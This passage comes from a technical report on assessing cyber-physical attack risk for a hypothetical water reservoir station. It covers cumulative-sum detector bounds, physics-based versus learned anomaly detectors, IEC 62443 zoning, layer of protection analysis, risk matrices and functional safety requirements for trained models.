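The detector alone therefore guarantees at most eight hours. The fastest hidden attack uses up T at once and then adds d every minute. It must also reach the full 500 mm just as the pump finishes filling the reservoir, which an attacker can arrange by choosing when to start.

These settings need a better predictor than the one described earlier. If predictions miss by 3 mm a minute and d is 1 mm, S climbs by 2 mm a minute with no attacker present and raises a false alarm about every eleven minutes. That predictor needs a d of perhaps 4 mm, which cuts the guarantee to 120 minutes. If most of its error comes from estimating customers' water use, a flow meter on the outlet pipe could reduce that error. If the usual miss falls to 0.4 mm, a d of 1 mm becomes workable and the guarantee lengthens by six hours.

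### Tighter settings and false alarms

The table compares four settings. Its last column is for a harmless 15-minute period in which the outlet meter lags behind a burst of demand and predictions are off by 2 mm a minute.

| d (mm a minute) | T (mm) | Least time to hide 500 mm | Alarm if someone falsifies 3 mm a minute | Harmless 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 240 minutes | Minute 21 | No alarm |
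| 1 | 20 | 480 minutes | Minute 11 | No alarm |
| 1 | 10 | 490 minutes | Minute 6 | False alarm |
| 0.5 | 20 | 960 minutes | Minute 9 | False alarm |

A tighter setting catches a careless attack sooner and forces a careful attacker to go more slowly. Each tighter setting also raises a false alarm during the harmless quarter of an hour. Halving T gains only ten minutes against the careful attacker, while halving d gains eight hours. But d has to stay above the predictor's usual error, so continuing to lower it requires better meters and predictions.

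Urbina and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a tank that overflows 0.3 metres above its high-water mark. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With a stateless test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause very frequent false alarms. With the cumulative sum, a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill. That is still eight or nine false alarms a day, several times what the waterworks operator already gets. The false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from eight hours of attack-free running, which is only long enough for about three false alarms.

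### Resetting the bound with an independent reading

The 480 minutes start when the attack starts, and the operator doesn't know when that was, so in practice n has to be counted from the last time somebody confirmed the reported level. If nobody has checked for 30 days, the bound on the hidden error is 43 metres, which doesn't limit the error at all in a reservoir less than 5 metres deep.

Operators can limit the hidden error by checking the level against an independent reading, such as a depth gauge painted on the wall or a second level sensor whose signal does not pass through the same controller. Suppose an operator compares the two every four hours and accepts a difference of up to 10 mm. Just before the next check, the hidden error is at most 10 + 240 + 20 = 270 mm, however long the attacker has been in the network. The longest interval that keeps it under 500 mm is 470 minutes, so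 one reading per eight-hour shift would come ten minutes too late. If someone needs an hour to reach the station and stop the pump, the interval can be at most 410 minutes.

Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved a more general version for linear systems. They protect some sensor messages with an authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Even if the attacker can falsify all the unprotected messages and knows the authentication schedule, either the hidden error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages kept control performance satisfactory. This could suit small devices, whose networks may not have room for a tag on every message. But the tag protects a reading only in transit, so an attacker who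 has logged in to the controller that computes the tags can get a valid tag for a false reading.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound follows from a short algebraic argument and holds for any residuals, but it applies to the water itself only if three conditions are met.

The operator needs to know the ordinary noise to set d and T. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold to match a desired false-alarm rate when the system's dynamics and noise statistics are known. Real errors tend to run in the same direction for a while, as on a hot evening, which makes false alarms more frequent than the calculation predicts.

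Frequent false alarms weaken the bound, because it covers only attacks that raise no alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also describes hidden attacks, which set off alarms as often as the detector's normal false alarms do. In the waterworks, such an attack could use up the margin suddenly, because the total restarts from zero after each alarm and the residual that sets off the alarm can be of any size. If the reported level jumps by 400 mm and the operator dismisses the alarm as a glitch, the predictor continues from the false level and most of the margin is gone. Operators therefore need an independent level reading after every alarm, even when false alarms are frequent.

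Besides the level, the predictor needs at least one measurement that the attacker has not falsified. If an attacker falsifies the level and the pump state together, as described earlier, the residual stays near zero, so no choice of d or T helps. The separately wired motor-current meter would help in that case. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can drive a plant to any state without a visible residual.

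Finally, the physical model has to be correct. A slow leak or a badly calibrated meter might make the prediction wrong by 0.2 mm every minute in the attacker's favour. This error adds to what the attacker can hide, so the margin lasts 480 / 1.2 = 400 minutes. Larger model errors cause false alarms. The worn pump from the drift example makes every prediction 4 mm too high, so S grows by 3 mm a minute and the alarm goes off in the seventh minute of every run. If an operator raises d to 5 mm to stop this, the guarantee falls to 96 minutes, before allowing for the model's own error.

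### Learned predictors and physical equations

The test works with any predictor. For a reservoir, engineers can write one down from the conservation of mass:

$$\text{area} \times \frac{\Delta\,\text{level}}{\Delta t} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}$$

If the reservoir's base is 100 square metres, the pump delivers 1.5 cubic metres a minute and customers use 0.5, the level should rise by (1.5 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.01 metres, or 10 mm, each minute. A learned predictor instead estimates the change from records of past operation. It needs no drawings and fewer meters, but it learns whatever patterns were usual in those records, including ones that physics doesn't require.

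In recent experiments, physical equations have mostly outperformed learned detectors where the process is simple and well metered. *PIA* (Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model to generate about twenty physical checks for a simulated town water network, such as tank balances and the relation between a pump's flow and its pressure. The model tested the checks on normal data and was not used once the detector was running. With the better of two language models, the checks reached an F1 of 0.878 on the test attacks, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors.

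The difference came mainly from attacks that the attacker concealed by replaying or shifting readings. In four of these, the physical checks kept the alarm on for 82% to 99% of the attack, while none of the six other detectors exceeded 36%. Ruzbahani and colleagues explain that a tank's level swings widely every day, so a moderate false offset falls within the range a detector has learned as normal. The pressures at two neighbouring stations on the same main hardly differ, so the same offset stands out when the two are compared.

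A simulation obeys its equations exactly, which favours a detector made of equations. The attacks came from an existing competition, so nobody had designed them to evade these checks. Even the physical checks flagged just 19% of one attack, which altered a tank-level reading only on its way to a controller. F1 fell by 0.28 when the language model had to write its checks from textbook knowledge alone, without seeing any data.

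On real equipment, which attacks physical rules can catch depends on which meters are installed. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracted rules such as mass balances from clean recordings of the SWaT testbed. Five rules caught 12 of the 35 recorded attacks, and nine caught 20. The rest affected parts of the plant without the necessary meters or stayed within normal noise. A waterworks with one reservoir and meters on both pipes is much easier to cover than a six-stage treatment plant like SWaT.

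Blakely's tests on the sodium facility show how well learned predictors detect slow falsification, though they included no detector built from plant equations. When a sensor drifted gradually, with occasional dropouts, the best older statistical method flagged every disturbed reading, while the best neural network flagged 10%. On the simulator, both had flagged all of them. When Blakely replaced live readings with a recording of earlier ones, every family of detector scored zero on both systems. At a steady state, old readings look just like current ones. Ruzbahani and colleagues caught replays only because the replayed readings were inconsistent with live readings from neighbouring equipment.

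A good average score is also a poor guide to the worst case, which is what the bound is for. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) examined a detector for hydraulic equipment that caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor. Each case in the audit paired a task with a group of one to four sensors, and in 64.7% of cases there was some small, deliberate manipulation that the detector could not detect. The detector compressed its residuals from 85 numbers to eight, so it missed changes that cancelled out in the compression. When it used all 85 numbers, the audit found no such cases.

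Learned predictors have the advantage when the equations for a process are hard to write. The pH process was strongly nonlinear, and the model that best limited the hidden attacker was a large one that Urbina and colleagues had fitted to data.

The two kinds of predictor can also be used to check each other. *BALLAST* (2026) runs a neural network that imitates the plant alongside a mass-balance monitor, and compares their results to help locate the problem. If the network's predictions match the sensor readings but the mass balance fails, someone has probably manipulated the readings in a way that the network has learned to accept. If the mass balance holds but the network's predictions don't match the readings, the network is wrong. In 100 trials that poisoned a tenth of the network's data, the defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 78.5% to 12.1%. An attacker can still evade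 both checks by altering readings and command logs together so that the mass balance holds.

In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) simulated a small power grid with a conventional model-based detector and derived the most damaging attack that the detector would miss. They then added a general forecasting model from Google that had not been trained on the grid's data. The forecasting model reliably detected the attack, but the simulated attacker did not know about it. A utility that bases its guaranteed time on a second predictor should recalculate that time for an attacker who knows about both predictors.

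## How is the risk assessed, step by step?

An assessor who knows a detector's false-positive rate and how long an attacker could hide from it may still have to decide whether a utility should rely on it, for what, and with which backup. The usual procedure for industrial networks comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 62443-3-2 (IEC, 2020), which requires the assessor to define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk in each, set a target security level for each, and document the security requirements. *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, guides rail operators through the same steps.

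The standard sets out what an assessor must do but doesn't prescribe a method. An industry guide to it, ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), describes a quick screening in which the assessor assumes that an attack succeeds. If the outcome is worse than the owner can tolerate, the assessor does a detailed assessment, which also estimates likelihood. The hypothetical waterworks can go through both, with failure rates that are also invented.

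### Define the system and the use of each output

The assessor draws a boundary around the station and lists every way across it. The boundary contains the level sensor, the pump, the float switch, the controller, the gateway with its modem, and the operator's alarm screen. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance also includes cloud services that do work for the plant, so if the vendor retrains the process detector on its own servers, those servers belong inside the boundary too. The ways across include the modem, the socket where a contractor plugs in a laptop, the vendor's update channel and the station door. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI changes security risk in critical infrastructure, also covers AI tools that staff use without approval or records. An engineer who pastes the station's alarm logs into a chatbot, for example, creates another way across the boundary.

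The assessor then writes down what happens after each detector flags something. The network detector writes to a log that a contractor reads on weekdays. The process detector raises an alarm on the operator's screen. Neither detector can stop the pump, and the assessor should forbid connecting either one to it without a new assessment.

The controller also has an ordinary alarm that uses a fixed rule, with no model, and goes off when the water reaches 4.1 metres. The gateway carries this alarm to the same screen. Engineers also use the gateway to change the controller's settings from the office.

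### Start with the consequences

The assessment starts with consequences because they are easier to agree on than attackers. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory. The team first agrees on how much harm the organisation could bear. It then lists events that would exceed that limit, drawing on human error, engineering failures, natural disasters and known attacks, and drops any that nobody could cause by cyber means. For the waterworks, the limit might be 12 hours without safe water for the town, or a flood in a neighbour's house.

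Two events pass that test. The reservoir can overflow or run dry. Running dry is probably worse, because a loss of pressure can let contaminants into the supply, even though the float switch draws attention to overflow. A station that stops sending data does no harm by itself, but the missing data can hide either event.

At this stage the assessor ignores every safeguard, including the float switch, and assumes that an attack will succeed. Both events are therefore intolerable, and the detailed assessment has to follow. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance acknowledges that this is the usual outcome unless the consequences are fairly trivial.

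Freeman and colleagues also score "attack breadth", which is how widely the owner has deployed the targeted technology and how hard that makes recovery. In one of their examples, a utility uses one maker's remote units throughout, and an attack on all of them creates more repair work than its staff can handle. If the waterworks' vendor installed the same gateway at 40 stations, assessing only one station will understate the risk.

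### Draw the zones and conduits

A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. Under IEC 62443-3-2, control equipment goes in a different zone from office systems, and safety equipment goes in its own zone. If the owner can't separate the safety equipment, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. Wireless devices, temporarily connected laptops and anything that connects from outside also get their own zones.

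| Zone | What is in it | Conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Float switch and the pump's power circuit | None, because the wire carries no data |
| Control | Controller, level sensor, pump | Readings to the gateway; settings from the gateway |
| Monitoring | Gateway, both detectors | Control zone, control room, vendor |
| Control room | Alarm screen, archive | Monitoring zone, office network |
| Visitors | Contractors' laptops | Control zone, during visits only |
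| Vendor | Training and update servers | Monitoring zone |

The drawing shows that both detectors, their model files and every alarm sit in or pass through the monitoring zone, and that a conduit runs from that zone back into the controller. An intruder in the gateway could therefore cause an overflow as well as hide one.

Stellios, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Risk assessment for IoT-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, rate a connected device by combining the access an attacker has to it with the path from it to the real target. The gateway scores badly on both, since it faces the internet and has a network link to the controller. Tampering with the level sensor requires a visit to the station. Stellios and colleagues treat attacks that need physical tampering as less likely than remote ones, which is reasonable for strangers but less safe to assume for staff. One of their cases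 is a fraud involving thousands of smart meters in Puerto Rico, which the FBI blamed on company employees who connected to the meters in person.

### List the threats

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains two public catalogues of attacks. ATT&CK for ICS describes techniques used against industrial control systems, and ATLAS describes attacks on machine learning, some of them known only from research. An assessor needs both because each covers little of the other's subject. For each conduit, the assessor identifies which of the listed attacks could use it. The table describes entries in plain language.

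| Threat | Catalogue | Where it applies | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a default password | ATT&CK for ICS | Gateway, controller | Poland |
| Suppressed or altered alarms | ATT&CK for ICS | Detector's threshold, 4.1-metre alarm | US controllers, 2026 |
| False readings | ATT&CK for ICS | Controller to gateway | False data on US operators' screens |
| Poisoned training data | ATLAS | Months of recording before training | Laboratory |
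| Tampered model from a supplier | ATLAS | Vendor's update channel | No documented case in OT |
| Evasion | ATLAS | Both detectors' inputs | Laboratory |
| Harmless inputs that set off alarms | ATLAS | Network detector | Laboratory, with simulated delays |

The assessor should note the catalogue's version, because names and reference numbers change between releases. The list should also cover honest mistakes, which the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance lists alongside nation states, criminals, activists and disgruntled employees. The Polish staff's factory resets are an example of such mistakes.

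A long list doesn't mean a high risk, and the catalogues don't rank their entries for a particular plant. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes also rating each entry by how much AI increases the threat's speed, scale or stealth. An exposed remote-access device rates high because automated tools make attackers more likely to target it. At the waterworks, this puts the modem at the top of the list and an attack that requires visiting the level sensor near the bottom.

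### Ask how each detector can fail

A machine-learning detector can miss an event, raise a false alarm, warn too late, stop working, or come under an attacker's control. The assessor asks what the consequences would be in each case.

| Failure | Network detector | Process detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an event | The intruder stays until something physical happens | The 4.1-metre alarm and the float switch still guard against overflow; nothing comparable guards against running dry |
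| False alarm | Costs the contractor reading time | About ten a week; the operator may start to dismiss everything on that screen |
| Late | The contractor reads about Friday night's intruder on Monday | No use against overflow after 20 minutes |
| Unavailable | A gap in the log | The 4.1-metre alarm stops too, and silence looks normal |
| Under an attacker's control | The log shows a quiet weekend | No alarms, and perhaps a false level on the screen |

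The 20 minutes are the difference between the time the water takes to reach the rim and the time it takes to cut the pump's power. If the relay that should stop the pump at 4.0 metres jams, the water reaches the rim at 4.8 metres 80 minutes later. A remote stop command would go through the same jammed relay, so somebody has to drive to the station and cut the power, which takes an hour.

The ordinary alarm at 4.1 metres comes ten minutes after the pump should have stopped and leaves ten minutes to spare. The process detector flags the mismatch between pump and level after about one minute. If snow stretches the drive to 75 minutes, only the detector warns early enough.

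### Rate the risk with protection layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified risk calculation that chemical companies developed in the 1990s. It became standard practice for British fuel depots after an overfilled petrol tank exploded at Buncefield in 2005. The reservoir closely resembles a fuel tank with a gauge, an alarm and an independent cut-off, although petrol is far more dangerous.

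The assessor starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when needed. Suppose a cause of overflow, such as the jammed relay, arises 0.1 times a year. The first draft of the calculation credits the detector with a failure probability of 0.1, the operator's ordinary alarm with 0.1 and the float switch with 0.01:

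$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00001 \text{ overflows a year}$$

That is one overflow in 100,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other. An attacker who controls the gateway disables the detector and the alarm together, so both factors become 1:

$$0.1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ overflows a year}$$

The risk is a hundred times higher for the same jammed relay. How much this matters on average depends on c, the share of the time in which an attacker holds the gateway:

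$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times \left[(1-c) \times 0.1 \times 0.1 + c\right]$$

If an intruder controls the gateway for 1% of the year (c = 1%), or about three and a half days, the result is 0.00002, double the original figure. If the intruder held it for eleven days, as long as the intruders spent in the smaller Polish heat plant's network, the result would be four times the original.

#### Shared parts without an attacker

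The first draft underestimates the risk even if nobody attacks the station. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written by British regulators and industry specialists after Buncefield, has detailed rules on what an assessor may count. A layer includes the alarm, the operator, the screen, the communications and the means of stopping the flow. The detector and the 4.1-metre alarm share the other four parts, so a strict assessor would count them as one layer. The assessor may also credit an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold risk reduction. The figure for the jammed relay is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, ten times the figure in the first draft.

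Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) similarly warned that it is hard to show that one operator's tasks are independent of each other. Under this strict count, the learned detector gets no credit against a jammed relay, because the ordinary alarm has already been given it.

The same guidance also forbids credit for an alarm that relies on the sensor whose failure started the incident. At the waterworks, if the level sensor stuck at 3.9 metres while the pump was running, the controller would never receive a reading of 4.0, and neither the 4.1-metre alarm nor the process detector would go off. The detector expects the level to rise by 1.0 centimetre a minute, so an unchanging reading scores 1.0 / 0.3 = 3.3, below its threshold of 4.

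#### Adding up the causes

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, shows that assessors can underestimate risk by looking at one cause at a time. His example is a petrol tank that could overfill for five reasons, including a stuck gauge, a wrongly chosen tank and a mistake aboard the delivering ship. The target was one disaster in ten million years. To meet it, the tank needed an extra safeguard that cut the risk by a factor of 60 if the assessor counted only the worst cause, and by a factor of about 220 if the assessor added all five together. Chambers worked for the British safety regulator and based the numbers on studies that companies had submitted, but he doesn't endorse them for use elsewhere.

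Suppose the waterworks' sensor sticks 0.15 times a year, at random moments. The pump takes 100 minutes to fill the reservoir from 3.0 to 4.0 metres, and the town takes 200 minutes to draw it down again. A third of the failures therefore happen while the pump is running and lead towards an overflow. The other two thirds happen while it is off, so the sensor reading never falls to 3.0 metres and the controller never starts the pump.

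| Cause | Times a year | Detector and alarm fail | Float switch fails | Result a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay jams with the pump on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 overflows |
| Sensor sticks with the pump on | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 overflows |
| Sensor sticks with the pump off | 0.1 | 1 | Does not apply | 0.1 dry reservoirs |

The estimate is now 0.0006 overflows a year, 60 times the figure in the first draft, and the stuck sensor causes most of them. The reservoir is estimated to run dry once in ten years, though the true rate is probably lower, because the water lasts at least ten hours and somebody may notice that the level on the screen hasn't changed all morning. But the British guidance gives no credit for occasional, unplanned checks, which is sensible because nobody can say how often they happen.

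The table also suggests a better use for the process detector. With the cumulative-sum test set to an allowance of 4 millimetres a minute and an alarm threshold of 20, it would flag the stuck sensor after four minutes with the pump on and after 21 with it off. If the pump is off on a night when the town uses little water, the alarm might not come until morning. An assessor could fairly give the detector some credit even though the sensor has failed, because the detector compares the sensor's readings with the state of the pump.

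### Why a frequency suits faults better than attacks

Di Maio, Mascherona and Zio point out in *Risk analysis of cyber-physical systems by GTST-MLD* that engineers have long analysed random component failures and deliberate attacks separately because the two differ so much. A failure rate of 0.1 a year for a relay has a clear meaning because engineers can count failures among many similar relays, and next year's relays will behave much like last year's. A relay's failure also isn't timed for when the float switch is broken, as an attack could be.

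If the utility keeps its maintenance calendar on the office network, an intruder who reads it can attack during the week the float switch is out for repair. The switch's failure probability is then 1, and nothing stops the pump from overfilling the tank. An attacker in the gateway can also cause the overflow by raising the controller's stopping level, and can disable the alarms as well. The calculation treats these as separate events.

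Attacks also cluster, so a long-run average would have given Minnesota's water utilities very little information about that night in July. And attackers respond to defences, so a count of attacks from before a utility closed its open modems doesn't predict what they will try afterwards.

Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2024) state in *AI security and cyber risk in IoT systems* that probabilistic data on the likelihood and consequences of IoT attacks do not exist. Even for cyber risk in general, the estimates of total cost that they collected range from $300 billion to more than $2 trillion. In response, they model how devices depend on each other and test the model on BoT-IoT, one of the datasets that Flood and colleagues criticised. BoT-IoT can't show how often attacks occur in practice, because the researchers who recorded it in a laboratory chose how many to launch.

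The detailed assessment still requires a likelihood. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance asks for an estimated frequency or probability and warns that ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate can lead to dangerous decisions.

### Risk matrices

Without data, many assessors turn to a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood such as "remote" with a severity such as "critical" to give a rating of low, medium or high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with these matrices. In one example, taken from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military matrix would rate the weekly leak as worse, even though the hourly one loses 52.5 pounds a week.

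Suppose the owner of the waterworks lets the process detector stop the pump, and each of its ten false stops a week costs $200 for a call-out. The false stops then cost $104,000 a year. An overflow that costs $500,000 and happens once in 1,000 years costs an average of $500 a year. The same military matrix can still rate both risks "medium", because it gives that rating both to a frequent event with negligible harm and to a remote event with critical harm.

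The categories themselves can leave gaps. In the example severity table from ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an outage at one site is high if it lasts more than seven days and medium if it lasts less than two. Four days without water has no category. (The guide does leave the real table to each company.)

Krisper also criticises a common engineering worksheet that multiplies ranks for severity and other factors, because a high rank for detectability lowers the total without reducing the hazard. This objection is right for a detector that only writes to a log, but weaker for one that gets an operator to the pump in time to intervene.

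### What can replace an attack frequency

Idaho National Laboratory avoids the question by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" get into the network. In the full CCE method, the team maps what each high-consequence event depends on, works out what an attacker would need to know, and tries to make the event physically impossible. Freeman and colleagues assume the attacker has every password, physical access, expert knowledge and the necessary tools. Such an attacker could wedge the float switch, so it offers no protection. The remedy would be something like an overflow pipe big enough to carry the pump's whole output to a drain.

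This approach needs no invented likelihood, and it is the best of the alternatives for events that an owner could not survive. It gives little help in choosing between two events of similar severity or deciding how much a small utility should spend. It also keeps part of the matrix problem, because an assessor who adds the severity scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5 treats labels as quantities.

#### Attacker capability levels

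Under IEC 62443, the owner decides what kind of attacker the system should withstand instead of estimating how often attacks will come. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies the standard to self-driving forestry machines, describes security levels from 1, the most basic protection, to 4, the most sophisticated. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attackers with simple means, level 3 against attackers with industrial skills and moderate resources, and level 4 against those with extensive resources and strong motivation. An assessor might set level 3 for the waterworks' monitoring zone because attackers have already rewritten controllers' programs at other utilities.

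These levels are only ranks, which is fine as long as nobody multiplies them. A bigger worry is that they separate attackers partly by skill, and AI has made skill with industrial systems easier to acquire. Someone with level 2 resources may now be able to do what once took a level 3 attacker, so a target level chosen a few years ago is worth reviewing.

#### Ranges instead of single figures

Krisper recommends that assessors estimate a plausible range for each factor, simulate many combinations, and plot the chance that losses exceed each amount. For the waterworks, the uncertain factor is how often someone takes over the gateway and keeps the pump running when it should stop. By CISA's count, roughly one water system in 1,500 was targeted in July 2026. At that rate, an average system would face 0.008 attacks a year, which would cause 0.00008 overflows after allowing for the float switch,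 well below the 0.0006 from faults. For a gateway on the open internet with its factory password, one attack every two years is a defensible guess. That gives 0.005 overflows a year, about eight times the figure for faults.

So attacks are either a minor part of the overflow risk or most of it, depending on a guess. The range shows this uncertainty, while a matrix would reduce it to one word. Running ten thousand simulations wouldn't narrow the range, because the simulation draws from the same guess. It is more useful to look for measures that make sense at both ends of the range.

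#### Bayesian models

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the events before it. *Automatic Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems* (Bhosale, 2025) uses one to combine safety and security in a single model, partly filled in automatically from design files and vulnerability scans, and tests it on a modular production system. This structure addresses the weakness of layer calculations because a single event, such as "attacker controls the gateway", can contribute to the failure of both the detector and the alarm, as c does in the formula above.

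Such a model can also change its estimate as evidence comes in. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* describes a defender who keeps a running belief about hidden compromise and combines weak signals, such as an odd login and a computer that has never run engineering software before. Suppose the waterworks starts with a 1% belief that someone holds its gateway. Then a strange night-time login appears, of a kind that turns up in half of all weeks with an intruder and in 2% of weeks without one:

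$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.20$$

At 20%, the formula's overflow figure rises about tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002 a year, which would justify sending someone to the station for a few days.

The starting 1% is invented, so the 20% calculated from it is also a guess. The evidence is more reliable, because an event 25 times as common with an intruder as without one multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 25 whatever the starting belief. But the 50% and 2% behind that ratio also need a source, and a detector's laboratory figures are a poor one. A large Bayesian network needs dozens of such numbers, so it can contain more hidden guesses than a risk matrix.

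### Choose a treatment

The owner can accept a risk, pass some of it to an insurer, or reduce it. Insurance can pay for flood damage, but it doesn't keep a town supplied with water. The assessor can compare ways of reducing the risk without estimating how often attacks happen, by separately calculating how often faults cause harm in a year and the chance of harm once an attacker controls the gateway. Each new safeguard in the table has a failure probability of 0.1, though for the cumulative-sum test this applies only to a stuck sensor.

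| Option | Overflows a year from faults | Dry reservoirs a year from faults | Overflow if an attacker runs the pump on | Dry reservoir if an attacker keeps the pump off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station as built | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | Certain unless someone notices |
| Cumulative-sum test on the gateway | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | Certain unless someone notices |
| Second high-level float switch | 0.00006 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | Certain unless someone notices |
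| Low-level float switch with its own phone line to the operator | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The change to the detector requires only software and helps a lot with faults, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the gateway. The low-level switch is the only option that helps with a dry reservoir whether a fault or an attacker causes it. An owner who can afford two of these options should probably choose the software change and the low-level switch, whether attacks come every two years or every thousand.

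The software change can be credited only if somebody shows that the detector catches nine out of ten stuck sensors at this station, which is what a failure probability of 0.1 means. A failure probability of 0.1 is also the weakest claim that engineers would give a formal safety integrity level.

Whatever risk remains needs the approval of the plant's management under IEC 62443-3-2. The assessor usually has no authority to accept it for them.

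### When to assess again

Some changes should reopen the assessment at once. The most important is a new use for a detector's output, especially any connection to the pump. A retrained model, a new threshold or a vendor update changes the detector. A replaced pump or sensor changes the normal behaviour the detector was trained to recognize. A new modem or remote login changes the zone drawing.

Events elsewhere count too, such as an attack on another site with the same gateway or an official warning about the controller's make. Results from the plant's own checks also count, which for the waterworks might be a failed float-switch test or a typical detector score that climbs from 1 to 1.3 while the pump runs. If nothing is reported for a year, the assessor should review the record anyway, because some changes go unreported.

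### The risk record

A record that fits on one page is more likely to be read. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how an organisation's risk registers feed into the overall risk picture that its senior managers use, so the record should make sense to someone who has never seen the station. The record below is for the process detector before the cumulative-sum test is installed. Where the assessor doesn't know something, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess.

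| Field | Entry for the process detector |
|---|---|
| Detector, version and owner | Process detector on the station gateway; model version and training dates; a named engineer |
| Inputs | Level and pump state, both from the controller |
| Permitted use | Alarm to the operator |
| Forbidden use | Stopping or starting the pump |
| Consequences it guards against | Overflow; dry reservoir |
| Zone and target level | Monitoring zone, security level 3 |
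| Threats | Entries from ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS, with catalogue versions |
| False-positive rate at this station | 0.1%, about ten alarms a week |
| Detection rate at this station | Unknown; staged tests due |
| Latest useful warning | 20 minutes after the pump should have stopped |
| Known blind spots | Stuck level sensor; false level and pump state together |
| If it stops working or an attacker controls it | The 4.1-metre alarm fails too; the control room treats silence as an alarm |
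| Parts it shares with other safeguards | Gateway, screen, operator, level sensor |
| Risk reduction claimed | None beyond the ordinary alarm |
| Risk from faults | 0.0006 overflows and 0.1 dry reservoirs a year |
| Risk if an attacker holds the gateway | Overflow 1 in 100; dry reservoir certain unless someone notices |
| Assumptions and unknowns | Failure rates of relay and sensor; how often attackers reach the gateway |
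| Treatment | Cumulative-sum test; low-level switch with its own line; a named person and a date for each |
| Fallback | Controller and float switch run the station; staff read the wall gauge every shift |
| Reopen the assessment if | New use, model, threshold, equipment or connection; failed test; attack on a similar site |
| Next review | One year from approval at the latest |
| Accepted by | A manager with authority over the station, with signature and date |

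## What evidence would justify relying on a learned detector for safety?

The risk assessment of the hypothetical waterworks assigned the process detector a 0.1 probability of missing a stuck level sensor, on condition that someone shows it catches nine out of ten. Engineers who design emergency stops and burner shut-offs have to provide similar evidence. Their discipline, functional safety, has settled rules for doing so, but those rules suit relays and ordinary programs much better than trained models.

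### Integrity levels

The main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that a plant seldom needs, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand. According to the instrument maker PR electronics, SIL 1 covers probabilities from just under 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 ends at 0.00001. The detector's 0.1 is where SIL 1 begins, and the float switch's 0.01 is at its strict end.

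A good failure figure isn't enough to establish a safety integrity level. According to ABB, which sells industrial control systems, verifying a level also involves architectural constraints, such as how many broken parts the system can tolerate, and systematic capability, which depends on how the designers worked. Working methods matter because design mistakes aren't random. If a programmer types a stopping level of 40 metres instead of 4.0, the controller fails every time. IEC 61508 addresses such mistakes through the development process, in which engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test it.

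### A model has no specification to check

The waterworks' controller fits this process well. The requirement "stop the pump at 4.0 metres" corresponds to one line of its program, which a reviewer can read and test at 3.99 and 4.01 metres.

Nothing similar exists for a neural network that has learned how the reservoir behaves. ISO and IEC discussed the problem in their technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). When engineers train a model, the training data they choose takes the place of a written specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace. Even a requirement that sounds complete, such as "detect all pedestrians," can leave gaps. It doesn't settle whether a person in a wheelchair counts, so the model's output depends on whether the training pictures included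 one.

Engineers can't retrain a learned detector to fix one behaviour without risking changes to others. If they add summer recordings to stop false alarms on hot evenings, the retrained model may respond differently to a stuck sensor. In ordinary software, they would keep those two behaviours in separate code and test each.

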